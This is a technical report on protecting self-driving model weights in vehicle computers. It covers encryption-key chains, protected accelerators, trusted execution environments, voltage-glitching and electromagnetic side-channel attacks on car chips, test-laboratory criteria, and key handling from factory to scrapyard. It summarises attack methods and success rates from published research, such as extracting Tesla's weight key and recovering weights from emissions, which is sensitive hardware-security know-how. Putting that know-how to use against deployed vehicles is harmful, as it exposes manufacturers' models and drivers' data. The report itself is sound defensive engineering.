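Tesla encrypts the car's flash storage as a whole, using an encryption engine between the main processor and the storage. That engine decrypts files automatically for software on the main processor, so it would not hide the weights from an attacker who controlled that software. Tesla adds a second layer for the weights alone, with its own key, and the car obtains that key as follows:

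1. The car's computer and Tesla's cloud authenticate each other. The computer uses a credential specific to its circuit board.
2. The computer requests the weight key and downloads the encrypted weights.
3. The server generates a temporary key pair. It combines the temporary private key with the computer's public key to produce a shared secret, and encrypts the weight key with a key derived from that secret. Only this computer can produce the same secret.
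4. The server signs the reply and sends it with the temporary public key and a tag that reveals any changes.
5. The computer checks the signature against a Tesla public key in its firmware. The security processor works out the shared secret, and the safety processor decrypts the weight key.
6. The computer encrypts the weight key again, this time with an AES key that belongs to its own chip, and saves the result on flash storage.

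When the car needs the model, the computer copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's protected memory. The safety processor unwraps the weight key with the chip's key, and the computer decrypts the weights in that memory. The car doesn't need to contact Tesla again, because it already has the wrapped key.

The design follows the chain of keys closely, but it has a weak point in step 5, when the readable weight key is in the safety processor's memory. An attacker who gets past secure boot with a voltage attack can extract this key, but the chip's own root and AES keys seem safe. The team recommends using hardware key slots, which let software use a key without reading it, wherever possible.

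A slot would remove the exposed copy of the weight key, but an attacker who controls the safety processor might still be able to make the chip decrypt the weights and write them somewhere else. The hardware should therefore also restrict where the decrypted weights can be written.

The reconstruction also shows no attestation of the car's software. Authentication in step 1 proves which computer is requesting the key, but not what software it is running. If Tesla has no further check, its server would send the key even to a computer whose secure boot had failed.

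### Tessera's decryption in transit

Tesla's scheme needs enough protected memory to hold the decrypted weights. Naskar's Tessera design instead leaves the weights encrypted in the shared memory. An encryption engine between that memory and the accelerator decrypts them as they pass through, one 64-byte unit (a cache line) at a time. The decrypted weights exist only briefly, in the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor cannot access.

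The engine uses AES in counter mode. It encrypts a counter to produce a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits, and combines this with the encrypted weights through XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the keystream contains a 1. The keystream does not depend on the weights, so the engine can compute it while the memory is still fetching them. For a cache line at physical address P, the counter is:

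CTR(P) = IV ‖ ⌊P / 64⌋

The counter consists of a 96-bit IV that differs for each model, followed by the 32-bit number of the cache line. This gives every line its own counter in up to 256 GiB of memory.

If two lines had the same counter, they would also have the same keystream. XORing the two encrypted lines would then cancel the keystream and leave the XOR of the two original lines. Many networks contain long runs of zeros, and if one of the lines is all zeros, the result is the other line, unencrypted. Including the address in the counter also prevents encrypted weights from decrypting correctly if an attacker moves them to another location.

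The formula needs two changes before anyone implements it. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte line needs four blocks of keystream, but the formula provides only one counter value. Reusing that value for all four blocks would cause the same leak within each line. Numbering the 16-byte blocks instead would solve this and still cover 64 GiB. The formula also requires the developer to know in advance the physical address where each car will load the weights. Counting from the start of the model, whose address the security processor would set, would avoid that.

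Nobody has built a Tessera chip, so only some of Naskar's results are measurements.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100% of weights recovered from an unprotected Xavier | Measured |
| On Orin, 12.1 nanoseconds to produce the keystream for a line and 38.7 to fetch the line | Measured, with encryption software in place of the planned engine |
| Fewer than 0.1% of reads delayed by a late keystream | Simulation of 100,000 reads |
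| 1.6% of memory bandwidth lost | Calculated |
| 0.04 mm² of chip area and 90 milliwatts | Calculated from figures for similar circuits |

The bandwidth figure is based on an estimate that the engine adds two clock cycles to each 128-cycle transfer. The calculation leaves out memory refreshes and competition from other parts of the chip, and Naskar calls the resulting speeds idealised upper bounds. In a driving computer, the camera hardware and the main processor use the same memory, so the real loss could be larger.

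Even a loss several times larger would probably be acceptable. A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. If a network needs all 33 to read its weights, a 1.6% loss adds about half a millisecond. Naskar calculates that an engine that started only after the data arrived would cut Xavier's bandwidth to 72%. The same network would then take 46 milliseconds per image, and the system would fall behind its cameras.

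Naskar also argues that encrypting memory in pages of 4,096 bytes can multiply memory traffic by 32, because the accelerator must fetch a whole page to use 128 bytes. This does not seem to apply to Orin, whose encryption method, AES-XTS, can decrypt part of a page. NVIDIA also says the added delay should not affect memory performance. Tessera's advantage over Orin's encryption is instead that only the accelerator receives readable weights.

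Tessera has a serious gap for use in cars, because counter mode hides the weights but does not detect changes to them. Someone who can write to the memory chips can flip chosen bits in the decrypted weights by flipping the same bits in the encrypted ones, and a few such changes could make a network misinterpret its input. Naskar considers this the most urgent problem and suggests an authentication code for every cache line, but has not yet worked out how long the checks would take. A vehicle maker should not use the design without such checks. Tessera also does not claim to resist voltage attacks, the kind that exposed Tesla's weight key.

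### The whole model in a trusted execution environment

Many driving computers already have a trusted execution environment, usually based on Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure side. Running the whole model on the secure side would hide it from the operating system without new hardware. But the secure side normally has little memory and no access to the accelerator.

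In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) ran DeiT-Small, an image classifier with about 21 million weights, on the secure side of a Jetson AGX Xavier. A straightforward version took 4.43 seconds per image. Compressing the network from 83 MB to 3.5 MB and using processor instructions that handle four numbers at once cut this to 1.08 seconds. Accuracy on a standard set of small images fell from 97.3% to 96.5%. On a harder set with 1,000 categories, compressed versions lost between three and four percentage points.

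Wilson and colleagues describe the result as on par with the board's graphics processor, which took 1.02 seconds. But that is a very slow baseline for such a small network, and about 30 times the 33 milliseconds a driving system has for each image. The prototype also passes its weights to the secure side through memory that the ordinary operating system allocates, so a product would have to keep the weights encrypted until they get there.

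Memory is just as limiting. The uncompressed classifier needed up to 155 MB while running. Thor's secure memory is 80 MB by default, according to a reply to somnus2021 in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* A manufacturer can change this, but a 20 GB network would need 250 times the default.

Moving the model to the secure side also brings in a lot of complicated software. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bug in the code that runs the network could expose the keys and update functions stored beside it. Its design, built on a small microcontroller, puts this code in a third area with fewer privileges than the secure side. This cut the code the system has to trust by almost 96% and added only 0.83 milliseconds to each run. The microcontroller is far less powerful than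 a driving computer, and the paper excludes physical attacks, but the separation would be useful in a car too.

### Shielding only part of the model

A common compromise is to run a few sensitive layers in the trusted execution environment and the rest on the accelerator. *TEESlice*, mentioned earlier, came out of a critique of this approach. Companies often retrain a public network on private data and only then choose which layers to hide. By then, the retraining has usually changed the exposed layers too, and an attacker can combine them with the public network to help rebuild the hidden ones.

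*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) compares five such schemes with TEESlice, which separates the public and private parts of a model before training. The public network stays unchanged and runs on the accelerator. The developer trains small additional pieces on the private data and runs them in the trusted execution environment, which also encrypts the data it exchanges with the accelerator. In tests with two image classifiers, attackers who trained a surrogate model did about as well against TEESlice as against a model when they could see only its answers. An extended version, *TEESlice* (2024), adds that the developer can save secure memory by removing unneeded private pieces during training, with little loss of accuracy.

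This could suit a company that builds on NVIDIA's public Alpamayo models, if small additions are enough for the driving performance it wants. A company that trains its own network from scratch has no public part to leave unprotected.

Other schemes let the accelerator work with disguised weights. The trusted execution environment adds random noise to the data, sends it to the accelerator and subtracts the effect of the noise from the result. For noise m and weights W, that effect is m × W, and calculating it takes as much work as the step meant for the accelerator. When Saini and colleagues used fresh noise each time with a language model of 8 billion weights, the first word of an answer would have taken 187 seconds.

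Designers therefore prepare a small number K of noise vectors in advance, together with their effects, and mix them in random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + αₖnₖ

This cut the wait to 3.61 seconds but broke the protection, because with ten prepared vectors, all the noise lies in a ten-dimensional part of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who controls the rest of the computer can identify that part from a few masked outputs and filter out the noise. In simulations of a published scheme, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in about six minutes, and the method also worked for a model with 405 billion weights. They assumed the trusted execution environment itself was perfect. Using more vectors would hardly help, because a secure memory of 128 MB has room for only about 56 per layer.

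A supplier that offers this kind of protection should be able to say whether it ever reuses noise. The same question applies to implementations of TEESlice, because TEESlice also masks the data it sends to the accelerator.

*Amulet* (2025) avoids switching between the trusted execution environment and ordinary hardware at every layer. The developer disguises the weights in advance, the whole network runs on ordinary hardware, and the trusted environment is used only at the beginning and the end. That would suit a driving system, which has little time to spare. The paper includes a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. A buyer should also ask what an attacker can learn by watching many runs, since that is how the prepared noise failed.

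Designs like these are easier to find than attacks on them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences addressed theft of intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attack papers did. The absence of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is secure.

### A protected accelerator

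Tesla's approach protects the accelerator's own memory, so the whole model can run there at full speed. On chips where other programs also use the accelerator, the secure and normal sides have to take turns. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for language models on mobile devices, reports a switching time of 32 milliseconds on a Rockchip processor if each side has its own complete driver. In a driving system, each switch would take almost as long as a camera frame. TZ-LLM instead leaves scheduling and power management to the normal side, and the secure side only starts protected jobs. A driving computer could also reserve one accelerator for the driving model and avoid switching altogether.

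Decrypting the weights takes time when the car starts. One processor core would need about four seconds to decrypt 20 GB at the speed Naskar measured for encryption software on Orin. Dedicated hardware could be faster, and the computer has to decrypt the weights only once per journey. Naskar objects that protected memory is unavailable to other programs even when no model is running. This matters on a phone, but a driving computer needs its model in memory for the whole journey anyway.

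The table compares the added processing time with the 33 milliseconds available per camera image. The tests used different models and hardware, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| Approach | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on the secure side | Small image classifier, Xavier | 4,430 ms per image |
| The same, compressed and optimised | Small image classifier, Xavier | 1,080 ms per image, some accuracy |
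| Part of the model, fresh noise | 8-billion-weight language model, server | Over 2,000 ms per word fragment |
| Part of the model, prepared noise | 8-billion-weight language model, server | About 7 ms per word fragment; insecure |
| Accelerator shared by two complete drivers | Rockchip processor | 32 ms per switch |
| Decryption on the way to the accelerator | Calculation only | About 0.5 ms per image |

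Of these approaches, only a protected accelerator looks both fast enough and reasonably secure for a large driving model. The trusted execution environment is still a good place for the keys and the code that handles them.

### What the chip makers document

A vehicle maker can't add a protected accelerator to a finished chip, so it has to find out what a chip offers before choosing it. Public documents are much clearer about secure boot and key storage than about model weights.

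NVIDIA's *Security Framework*, the overview for version 7 of its automotive operating system, says that the system keeps root keys and configuration data confidential and gives applications access to encryption hardware, but it doesn't mention model weights. The Jetson documentation describes protected regions of memory in which the memory controller controls which parts of the chip have access. In principle, a developer could put the weights in a region that only the accelerator can read, but NVIDIA's description gives no ready-made procedure for this.

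NVIDIA sells data-centre graphics processors with "confidential computing", which encrypts memory and supports attestation. According to a reply to the NVIDIA forum question *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor (Blackwell GPU)*, Thor does not seem to support the feature, which is only for separate graphics cards. The reply is not a specification, but it is a good reason to ask NVIDIA before planning around the feature.

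Qualcomm (2025) lists secure boot and secure firmware updates among the functions of its Snapdragon Ride platform. For the newer Snapdragon Ride Elite, Qualcomm's *QAM8797P* mentions "hardware-rooted security" and isolation between functions, and the *Snapdragon Cockpit Elite Snapdragon Ride Elite Product Brief* describes software that runs several operating systems separately on one chip. Neither document specifies whether the accelerator can hide weights from those operating systems. Qualcomm's *Security features*, which covers its industrial chips, documents a TrustZone-based environment, key management and storage encryption. These are useful parts of the chain of keys, but they do not establish where the weights become readable.

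AMD (2024) describes a chip for cars, the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, with secure boot, a separate unit for managing keys while the system runs, and AES-XTS encryption in its memory controllers. AMD's *Automated Driving Domain Controller with Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2* gives a memory bandwidth of up to 170 GB per second with encryption. Naskar estimated area and power for 22.4 GB per second, and the same arithmetic at 170 GB per second gives about 0.3 mm² and 0.7 watts, which is still modest for a driving computer. But as on Orin, encryption in the memory controller does not by itself keep privileged software from reading the weights.

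Chip makers often share detailed security manuals only under a confidentiality agreement, so these gaps do not prove that the functions are missing. Before choosing a chip, a vehicle maker can ask for a diagram that shows every place where the model key or the weights are readable, and which processors and programs can access each place. If the operating system can read any of them, an attacker who gains administrator rights may not need to break the encryption.

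## Testing the protection against someone who holds the computer

A diagram of where the keys and weights can be read describes a chip that is working correctly. Someone who owns the driving computer can disturb the chip until it produces an error, or measure it while it runs normally. Researchers have done both on hardware for cars and robots. For a large driving model, disturbing the chip is currently the greater danger, because a single error can expose the key that decrypts the whole file.

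### How the attacks work

Chips work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. Fault injection briefly pushes a chip outside these limits. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, but occasionally one flips a bit or makes the processor skip an instruction. If that instruction was part of a security check, the computer may start software it should have rejected. One success can be enough if other protections rely on that check. According to Breier and Hou, the equipment costs tens of dollars for voltage attacks and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulse attacks.

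Safety engineering is not enough to protect a car's computer from someone who holds it. Some car processors run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which catches random errors. Breier and Hou cite an experiment in which researchers disturbed such processors, even though the processors had the industry's highest safety certification.

In a side-channel attack, the chip works correctly while the attacker measures its power use or radio emissions, which vary slightly with the data it processes. A single measurement is usually too noisy to reveal a secret, so the attacker takes many, with different known inputs. The attacker then guesses values for a small part of the secret, calculates how the measurements should vary if each guess were right, and keeps the guess that matches best.

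Neural networks are open to this method because they add up their results in small steps. Each step multiplies an input x by a weight w and adds the product to a running total s:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

An attacker who knows the previous total and the input has to guess only one weight. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so a computer can try them all. The difficulty is that a driving model may have billions of weights, whereas a 256-bit encryption key has only 32 bytes, which an attacker can often recover one at a time.

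### Faults in car computers

Kühnapfel and colleagues used a voltage attack to make Tesla's Hardware 4 start software that Tesla had not approved. They succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts over half an hour, or about once every six seconds. They measured this rate on only one chip, so other units may be easier or harder to attack.

The six seconds do not include preparation. The team spent several months getting the attack to work on the previous computer, Hardware 3, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). Keysight, which sells test equipment and so has an interest in the subject, considers much of that time unnecessary and thinks any professional hardware laboratory could demonstrate the same problem. The team had to do more work on the circuit board for Hardware 4 but found no new protection against the attack.

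The Hardware 3 attack gave the researchers software, user data and a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers, according to the CCC summary of their 2023 talk. On Hardware 4, they found that the corresponding board key and the weight key were both exposed, because software on the chip handles them in readable memory. The root key seemed safe because the encryption hardware loads it directly into a key slot.

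Designers should therefore assume that secure boot will eventually fail, and check what an attacker could read afterwards. Any key that works in more than one car belongs in a slot. Designers should also consider whether the company can replace a leaked key. Tesla could presumably refuse connections from a computer whose board key has leaked, but a leaked weight key will always open the files that Tesla encrypted with it.

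Voltage attacks on this kind of hardware date back to at least 2021, when Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2 chip on a developer board (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*). Tesla's driving computers contained this chip before Hardware 3, and Mercedes-Benz also used it for infotainment. The researchers reactivated a start-up program that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables before sale, and ran their own code with the highest privileges. This gave them the keys to later stages of the start-up process.

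Their search took about eight hours to produce the first successes, after which they could repeat the attack in under ten seconds. NVIDIA could not easily fix the flaw with an update. It confirmed the finding and said all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. A vehicle maker that relies on this statement should ask for the test results behind it.

Electromagnetic pulses also work on production car parts. Pozzobon and co-authors (2023) used them on gateways, the computers that pass messages between a car's internal networks, from Volkswagen and BMW. They ran their own code on both without modifying the hardware, and randomly chosen settings were enough. In *Three Glitches to Rule One Car*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues (2025) attacked the computer of a connected electric car. According to Breier and Hou, the team took over all three of its subsystems, two through the supply voltage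 and one with electromagnetic pulses. A test that covered only the supply voltage could have missed the weakness in the third subsystem.

An attacker can cause some faults without physical access. Processors can change their own voltage and clock speed to save energy, and researchers have used these controls to break two trusted execution environments, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX. Oesch and colleagues stress that these are older results on specific chips. Still, an intruder who controls a driving computer's operating system might try the same attack, so a test should include it.

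### Reading the weights from emissions

Horvath and colleagues presented BarraCUDA, an attack that uses electromagnetic emissions, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested it on two small NVIDIA boards running EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
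| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Horvath and colleagues recovered only a tiny part of the classifier, which has about 5.3 million parameters. Each parameter takes six minutes to analyse, so one computer would need about 60 years to analyse them all. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand computers could do it in about three weeks. At the same rate, a driving model with 10 billion weights would occupy those thousand computers for 114 years. Horvath and colleagues don't expect the number of measurements to grow with the number of layers. They consider a full extraction of the classifier beyond their own means, but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

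The newer board was harder to attack in one respect, because it multiplies four 8-bit weights in a single step. Beyond the first layer, an attacker has to guess all four together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The team described ways around this problem but did not show that they work in practice.

The attack also rests on several assumptions. The researchers knew the network's architecture and had an identical board on which they could run it with their own weights to learn where it leaked. They could open the device, remove its heat sink and record millions of runs with inputs they knew. For the 8-bit weights, they sometimes had to choose the inputs.

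A car maker can make some of these conditions harder to meet. Encrypting the compiled model hides the architecture at first, although other researchers have recovered architectures from emissions. Secure boot should stop an attacker from running test networks on a second driving computer, but the attacker might be able to use a development kit with the same chip instead. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a car maker cannot do once a customer owns the car.

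*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the attack to Tensor Cores, which do most of the multiplication in large networks on NVIDIA chips. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. A weight took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 measurements on average, though about 10,000 were enough in one case. The paper compares this with millions for BarraCUDA, but the average for 8-bit weights in the BarraCUDA paper was also about 300,000. The main advance is that the attack now works on the hardware that large networks use.

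The Kraken paper also points out that an attacker may not need every weight. Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA, and only those are secret. At BarraCUDA's speed, a thousand computers could analyse 10 million additional weights in six weeks. The team has not demonstrated this, and language models are harder to attack because an attacker cannot freely choose the numbers that enter their layers. Even so, a company that builds on a public driving model should not count on the size of the whole network to protect the weights it added.

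In another experiment, the Kraken team picked up weight-related signals from a desktop graphics card one metre away, through glass. They made two million recordings and assumed they already knew the seven weights before the one they were looking for. Even then, the correct value ranked first in only one of three cases. They do not consider the attack practical yet, so a stranger standing beside a parked car is not currently a realistic threat to the weights.

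Decrypting the model file opens a more urgent side channel. Decrypting 20 GB takes 1.25 billion AES operations, and if they all use the same key, a single start-up gives an attacker a great deal to measure. Breier and Hou cite a 2008 attack that cloned a car's remote control from only ten power measurements. The remote control had no protection against such attacks. A modern encryption engine may be far more resistant, but the vehicle maker needs evidence that it is.

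### How much the countermeasures help

Bittner and colleagues recommend combining two defences against faults. Voltage monitors, which are common in smart cards, can detect a disturbance and stop the chip. Careful programming can prevent a single fault from being enough to defeat the protection, for example by performing each critical check twice and using codes for "approved" and "rejected" that differ in many bits. Neither defence is complete. A monitor may miss disturbances of an unusual shape, and an electromagnetic pulse can cause a fault without touching the power supply. No existing model of faults covers every mistake a processor can make.

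Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can deliberately trigger a tamper alarm may be able to shut down a device at a critical moment. In a car, the safest time to react strictly is at start-up, when the computer can refuse to decrypt the model. If an alarm occurs while the car is moving, the computer should record it and keep driving, or hand control to a backup that can stop the car safely.

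Metal shielding and hard resin over the circuit board, both of which NVIDIA suggested for the Tegra X2, make the chip harder to reach. They mainly slow down someone who has one computer and little time. An owner can remove them, and Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker might even move the chip to a custom board. Shielding would stop the signals that the Kraken team picked up at a distance, but is much less effective against someone who can open the case.

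Key slots give more protection for their cost because they limit what an attacker gains from a successful fault attack. They do not stop a side-channel attack on the operation that uses the key. Against that attack, Breier and Hou recommend hardened encryption hardware and limits on how often the chip uses a key. Encrypting the model file in sections, each with its own key, would reduce the number of measurements an attacker could collect for any one key.

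Masking protects the calculation by splitting each sensitive value into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals the value. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural networks whose chip area multiplied by running time was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected designs. On a chip of the same size, the calculation would take about five times as long. If the system has 33 milliseconds to process each camera image, a masked network would be fast enough only if the unmasked version took no more than six or seven milliseconds. Masking the encryption engine makes more sense, because the engine is a small part of the chip and masking it doesn't slow the network once the weights are decrypted.

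Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs its multiplications in a random order, so an attacker doesn't know which measurement belongs to which weight. But researchers have recovered the order from the emissions the chip gives off while choosing it. The random-number generator and the program that sets the order therefore need as much protection as the weights.

Horvath and colleagues suggest another change for 16-bit networks that adds little overhead. Many layers add a fixed number, the bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip starts the sum with the bias instead of zero, an attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they tested, because those store the bias in a different number format.

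A computer could also rearrange the weights regularly without changing what the network does. Suppose one layer has weights W and biases b, and the next has weights V. The computer can reorder the first layer's neurons with a matrix P and multiply each by a positive number with a matrix D:

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

The next layer exactly reverses both changes if the function between the layers is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Measurements from before and after a rearrangement no longer match, so the attacker cannot simply average them.

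Oesch and colleagues list several limits to this idea, which also appears in a 2024 patent application. It does not work with some other common functions, and rounding can make the results differ slightly. It does nothing against an attacker who trains a surrogate model. How often the computer rearranges the weights also matters. At 30 images a second, a network runs 108,000 times in an hour, about as many measurements as the Kraken team needed for a typical weight. Rearranging the weights only at start-up would leave enough time for an attack, while rearranging them for every image would take processing time and memory. Nobody has established how much protection rearranging the weights adds to masking and shuffling.

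For a large driving model, fault protection and key handling should come before measures that hide the network's calculations. The order may be different for a company whose secret is a small set of additional weights.

### What to ask of a test laboratory

Before paying for a test, a vehicle maker should ask the chip maker what evidence already exists. Breier and Hou suggest asking which secrets the chip processes outside its security module, which operations the chip maker claims are resistant to attack and in which configuration, and how the chip reacts when it detects a fault. SAE J3101-4, an industry document published in 2026, provides common terms for these discussions. A certificate is useful only if it covers the operation that protects the model, in the configuration that the car uses.

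Breier and Hou do not accept a description of the countermeasures as evidence that they work, because some have failed in tests. One cipher relied on parity bits, which reveal when a single bit has changed, but a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once.

If the existing evidence is not enough, the vehicle maker can commission a test. The figures below are illustrative and assume a driving computer whose weights are the same in every car.

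| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain readable weights, or any key that works in more than one car |
| Attacker's budget | Three experts, three months, $100,000 of equipment |
| Samples | Ten production units from at least three batches, plus two development boards |
| Information | Design documents, source code of the start-up software, earlier test reports |
| Attacks included | Debug ports; voltage, clock and electromagnetic faults; faults triggered by software; side channels during key handling and decryption |
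| Attacks excluded | Lasers and probes inside the chip, with a written reason |
| Pass | Goal not reached within the budget, and no result that suggests a slightly larger budget would be enough |

The test's goal should be what the attacker wants. If the goal were only to extract the chip's root key, Hardware 4 would apparently have passed, even though the weight key was exposed. Testers should still report partial successes, because running unapproved software may endanger people even if the weights stay secret.

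The laboratory has three months, while attackers have as long as the cars remain in use and can share what they learn. Giving the laboratory confidential documents partly compensates for this difference. The laboratory should also adapt its attacks to the countermeasures, since an attack designed for an unprotected chip is a poor test of a protected one.

Most of the samples should be production units, as in the debug-port check on suppliers. The laboratory needs several because chips vary and some will break. For debug ports, Breier and Hou would have the laboratory try to defeat the lock itself, including by fault injection and by returning the chip to an earlier life-cycle stage, such as factory test mode.

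If a laboratory makes n independent attempts in a fault test and none succeeds, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The average wait for a success is then probably at least a third of the test's duration. If the half-hour run on Hardware 4 had produced no successes, it would have shown only that an attacker needs ten minutes or more on average.

The laboratory would have to test for three months without a successful attack to show that a prepared attacker would need over a month. It could instead test three units for one month, if they behave alike. The result applies only to the settings the laboratory tried, and an attacker may find better ones. The laboratory's report should include the number of attempts, the range of methods, how often the chip malfunctioned without revealing a secret, and how often its detectors detected the attack. If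 the chip often malfunctioned undetected, passing the test is weak evidence that it is secure.

Side-channel tests need a different criterion. The vehicle maker should ask how many measurements the laboratory needed to recover one byte of the key or, if it recovered none, how many it took. Laboratories commonly compare two sets of measurements, one with a fixed secret and one with random secrets, and treat a statistical difference above a threshold as a possible leak. This finds weak spots quickly, but a leak may be too small to exploit, as the experiment at one metre showed. A chip can also pass because the probe was in the wrong place.

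Testers can reasonably exclude some attacks. Probing inside a chip takes expensive equipment and can destroy the sample, so a company may decide to accept that risk. But if every car carries the same weights, an attacker can destroy a few computers and try again on another. Oesch and colleagues want anyone who claims physical protection to list the attacks the testers tried, the ones they left out and the ones the design counters. A vehicle maker can use that list to correct its feasibility ratings and see which risks it has accepted without a test.

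The first test is best done on a development board before the vehicle maker chooses the chip. The earliest start-up code is permanently built into the chip, so a flaw found there after production begins may remain for the life of the cars. A second test, on production units, can check whether the supplier has set the fuses, keys and debug ports as agreed.

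## Keeping control through updates, repair and disposal

A test laboratory examines perhaps ten driving computers, but thousands more are sold in cars and stay in use for as long as the cars last. The developer should therefore assume that someone will eventually break into one. The damage then depends mostly on what the attacker can learn from that computer about the others.

### What one captured computer reveals

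Car makers have made the mistake of relying on one manufacturer or master key for many vehicles. Breier and Hou describe two attacks in which someone with that key could clone a remote control after intercepting one or two of its radio messages.

Take the 80,000 cars in the fictional inventory, and suppose an attacker has bought one scrapped driving computer and extracted every key in it.

| What the attacker wants next | One permanent key for the fleet | Separate keys for each car |
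|---|---|---|
| Weights of the current release | Already has them | Already has them |
| Recordings stored in another car | Needs only a copy of that car's storage | Has to break into that car's computer |
| To pose as another car to the update server | Can pose as any of the 80,000 | Has to break into that car's computer |
| Weights of the next release | Needs only the encrypted file | Needs a computer that the server still accepts |

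Separate keys protect the other drivers' data and the update server, but not the current weights, which are the same in every car.

Separate keys can also protect later releases. Suppose the developer publishes four releases a year for five years, each with a new model key. With a permanent fleet key, an attacker needs only one captured computer to decrypt all 20. With separate keys, the attacker may need up to 20 computers if the developer notices each captured one and blocks it before the next release, but one is still enough if nobody notices. Separate keys are therefore much more useful if the developer knows which computers are still in cars.

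### What researchers have found in used parts

Kühnapfel's team bought a Tesla circuit board from a local scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. The Wall Street Journal also obtained driving computers from salvaged Teslas and had hackers extract the raw Autopilot data. Its reporters used the data and official crash reports to help re-enact 222 crashes, according to Notebookcheck.

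Other vehicle computers are even cheaper. For *Privacy Implications of Personally Identifiable Information in Discarded Vehicle Entertainment Systems*, Acharya, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) bought used BMW, Jeep and Honda units on eBay for $20 to $100 each. They found contacts, photos, locations and a login token for a Honda account. If the previous owner had used the same account for a newer Honda, the token could have let a stranger track and unlock that car.

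A communications unit from a BYD Seal contained unencrypted Wi-Fi credentials and location logs, according to Quarkslab's *Tearing down a car telematic unit and finding an accident on Facebook*. The logs traced the car from a factory in China, through its use in Britain, to where it was dismantled in Poland. Quarkslab's researcher had bought the unit from a Polish salvage yard through an online marketplace (iTnews' *Dead cars tell tales by storing data that's never wiped*).

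Most of these finds were personal data, not driving models. They still show that strangers end up with vehicle computers that hold their original data, and that a unit can end up two countries away from where the car maker shipped it.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

The table lists what a vehicle maker or developer can do at each stage.

| Stage | Revoke or erase | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Loading keys in the factory | Test keys; all keys in units that fail inspection | Each unit's serial number and public key |
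| Closing the debug ports | Debug and factory-test access | The port and fuse settings, read back from the finished unit |
| Update | The previous model and its key, once the new release works reliably | The release on each computer |
| Workshop visit | The workshop's access, when the job ends | Who connected to which car, and what they changed |
| Replacement | The old unit's credentials and model key | Both serial numbers, and where the old unit went |
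| Resale | The previous owner's data and account access | The date of the reset |
| Write-off or scrapping | Credentials immediately; the model key once nobody needs the unit as evidence | Who has the computer |

In the factory, it is safest to load the device key first and the model last, so that a computer stolen from the warehouse contains no weights. The vehicle maker still needs the model for final checks on the finished car, so the production line needs a reliable connection to the key server. Leftover test software is a particular risk because an attacker may be able to reactivate it, as Bittner and colleagues did on the Tegra X2. A vehicle maker can't remove such software from a purchased chip, but it can delete its own test tools instead of switching them off.

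UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to protect software updates against forgery and tampering. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Approval authorities audit the maker's update process, and the closest industry standard is ISO 24089, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. But the regulation does not require makers to keep an update's contents secret, so a maker could comply while sending its model unencrypted.

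A forged update could instruct the car's computer to export its weights, so protection against forgery also helps prevent theft. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, divides the authority to issue them between two servers. One lists all approved files, with signatures from keys that the maker keeps offline. The other specifies which of those files a particular car should install. The car accepts a file only if both servers give the same hash for it, so an intruder who takes over the second server cannot send the car their own program. Version numbers stop the car from accepting an old release, and expiry dates help it detect when someone is withholding new ones.

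Uptane's signatures don't hide the model, so the developer still has to encrypt it. Each computer also sends a signed report of the software it has installed. The developer can use these reports to spot a serial number that appears in two cars, or a request from a computer that should be in a scrapyard.

Many computers also hold two models so that they can restore the earlier version. The old model should be deleted after a trial period of perhaps a few weeks.

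**Workshops and spare parts.** Annex 5 of UNECE Regulation 155 lists several workshop risks, including maintenance engineers tricked into loading malware, devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and data left on garage servers. A workshop that replaces a windscreen has to recalibrate the camera behind it, but it doesn't need to open the model. Its tools can pass an encrypted update to the car without the decryption key. Permission to change security settings can be limited to one car and expire after a few hours.

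New spare computers can leave the warehouse without a model and download it after installation. Salvaged ones are harder to handle, but the server could erase each unit, issue new keys and link it to its new car, so the developer also knows where it is. Refusing all salvaged units would make repairs more expensive and create unnecessary waste. If a unit's serial number belongs to a stolen car or is still active in another one, the server should refer the case to a person for review, since the buyer may be innocent.

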